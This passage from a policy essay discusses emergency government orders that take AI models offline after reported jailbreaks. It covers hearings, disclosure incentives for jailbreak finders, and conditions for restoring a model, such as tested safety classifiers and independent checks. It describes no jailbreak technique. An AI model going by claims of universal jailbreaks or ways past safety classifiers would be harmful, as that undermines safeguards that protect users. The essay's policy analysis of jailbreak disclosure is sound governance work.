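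Neither proposal gives customers much of a role. Anyone can comment on NHTSA's initial decisions, but a hospital that depends on a model would have to persuade the developer to speak for it. A short form for critical users to request exemptions would help, and officials could process the requests while the order was in force.

### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

One objection is that these steps take too long. An attacker can use a jailbreak within minutes of learning it, while even NHTSA's urgent case about DTN air bag inflators took about six months. A government that gave every developer ten working days to respond could act much too late.

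But an official can issue an emergency order first and hold the hearing later. In American courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days. The other side gets a hearing at which the judge decides whether to continue the restriction. The EU's emergency procedure and the FRONTIER Act work similarly.

The length of the first order matters a lot. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days is more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model offline for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. A hearing would reduce this problem if officials held it within days.

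A better starting point would be an order that expires after about a week. Officials should provide written grounds on the first day, even if only a page long, because anyone with enough evidence to take a product from millions of people can summarise it that briefly. A week should usually be long enough for a second team to repeat a documented jailbreak and for the company to reply in writing. If the tests confirmed a grave danger, officials could extend the order once, but would have to publish their reasons.

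If the review of an emergency order comes afterwards, it may never happen. Once the company has its model back, it has little reason to keep fighting a government it needs to work with. Legion's case ended that way. The law should therefore require a review of every emergency order, even one that officials have already lifted.

### Why a finder might stay silent

All of these procedures depend on someone reporting the jailbreak. A carmaker must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of finding one, but no equivalent federal duty exists for jailbreaks.

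Developers have made promises instead. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and let it test the new safeguards. It also opened a reporting channel for outside researchers. It did not define "significant" or set a deadline for notifying officials, so it could take weeks to tell them without breaking its promise.

Other developers offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, where users can mark an answer as unsafe but can't explain how they got it or learn what happened to their report. Researchers also take a legal risk, because testing for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's rules and the normal protections for security research may not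 cover it.

Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a record of known risks could help someone sue the company for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to let researchers tell governments and other affected companies about a problem before it is fixed, and describe their work publicly once a fix is in place. Their proposed outside body would notify all affected developers at once and give them a limited time to fix the problem before publication.

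The June order gave people who find weaknesses another reason not to report them, since two of Anthropic's models were offline within days of Amazon's report. A company in Amazon's position might keep quiet to protect its investment or its own access to the model. In July 2026 a researcher who claimed to have found a universal jailbreak withheld it, citing fear of more bans. The claim may have been false, and nobody could check it while the method stayed secret. If it was true, the developer lost a chance to fix the weakness, and anyone else who found the technique could still use it.

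Governments could reduce this fear by promising in advance that a confidential report will normally lead to a fix, with withdrawal only for a narrow set of grave dangers. Maldonado also proposes legal protection for good-faith research and the confidentiality of reports. Such a promise would be hard to believe while officials can still send an "is informed" letter at any time, which is another reason to limit that power by law.

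### Conditions for bringing a model back

Officials should set the conditions for lifting an order when they issue it. Otherwise a company has to guess what will satisfy them, and they can keep adding demands that have nothing to do with the danger. Four conditions seem reasonable, and Fable 5's return met them only in part.

| Condition | What it should include | What the public learned in June 2026 |
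|---|---|---|
| A tested fix | Results for new variants and for harmless requests, as well as the reported technique | The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and flagged more harmless coding requests |
| An independent check | Outside testers' own account of what they tried and found | Anthropic's description of CAISI's opinion |
| A published reason | The original danger and what has changed since | Brief statements about progress, safeguards and risk |
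| Continued monitoring | A later test, with a date for publishing the result | Anthropic's promises to monitor reports and share information with the government |

Anthropic disclosed the most about the fix, but the independent check is harder to judge. If CAISI was as impressed by the old safeguards as Anthropic says, its opinion does not explain why the model had to go offline on 12 June but could return on 1 July.

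CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the department that imposed the order. Its staff could feel pressure to find a danger that justifies the order, or to approve a fix once their superiors want a deal. The FRONTIER Act would create licensed outside assessors for the largest developers, and these could do the checking. But each developer would choose its own assessor and might favour a lenient one. For a decision to restore a withdrawn model, the government could choose the assessor from a list both sides had accepted beforehand.

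The published reason for the models' return was the weakest part of the process. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that the company had agreed to work on protocols and standards. In his letter of 30 June, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes, he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. He wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

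A model should not always need a fix before it returns to use. If the independent check shows that a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, officials should lift the order immediately and say that they were mistaken. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon technique, the July classifier was unnecessary.

Monitoring should continue after the model returns, because later changes to a classifier can undo the fix. The government could ask for repeat tests after one month and six months, with a short public summary of each result. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it gave no date for reporting whether the fix still worked.

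Someone also has to decide when the company has met the conditions. The four House members asked Lutnick who in the administration had that authority. In practice, he imposed and lifted the order himself, and Anthropic could only negotiate with him. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would still decide first but would have to lift the order once the company met the stated conditions. A judge could enforce that duty.
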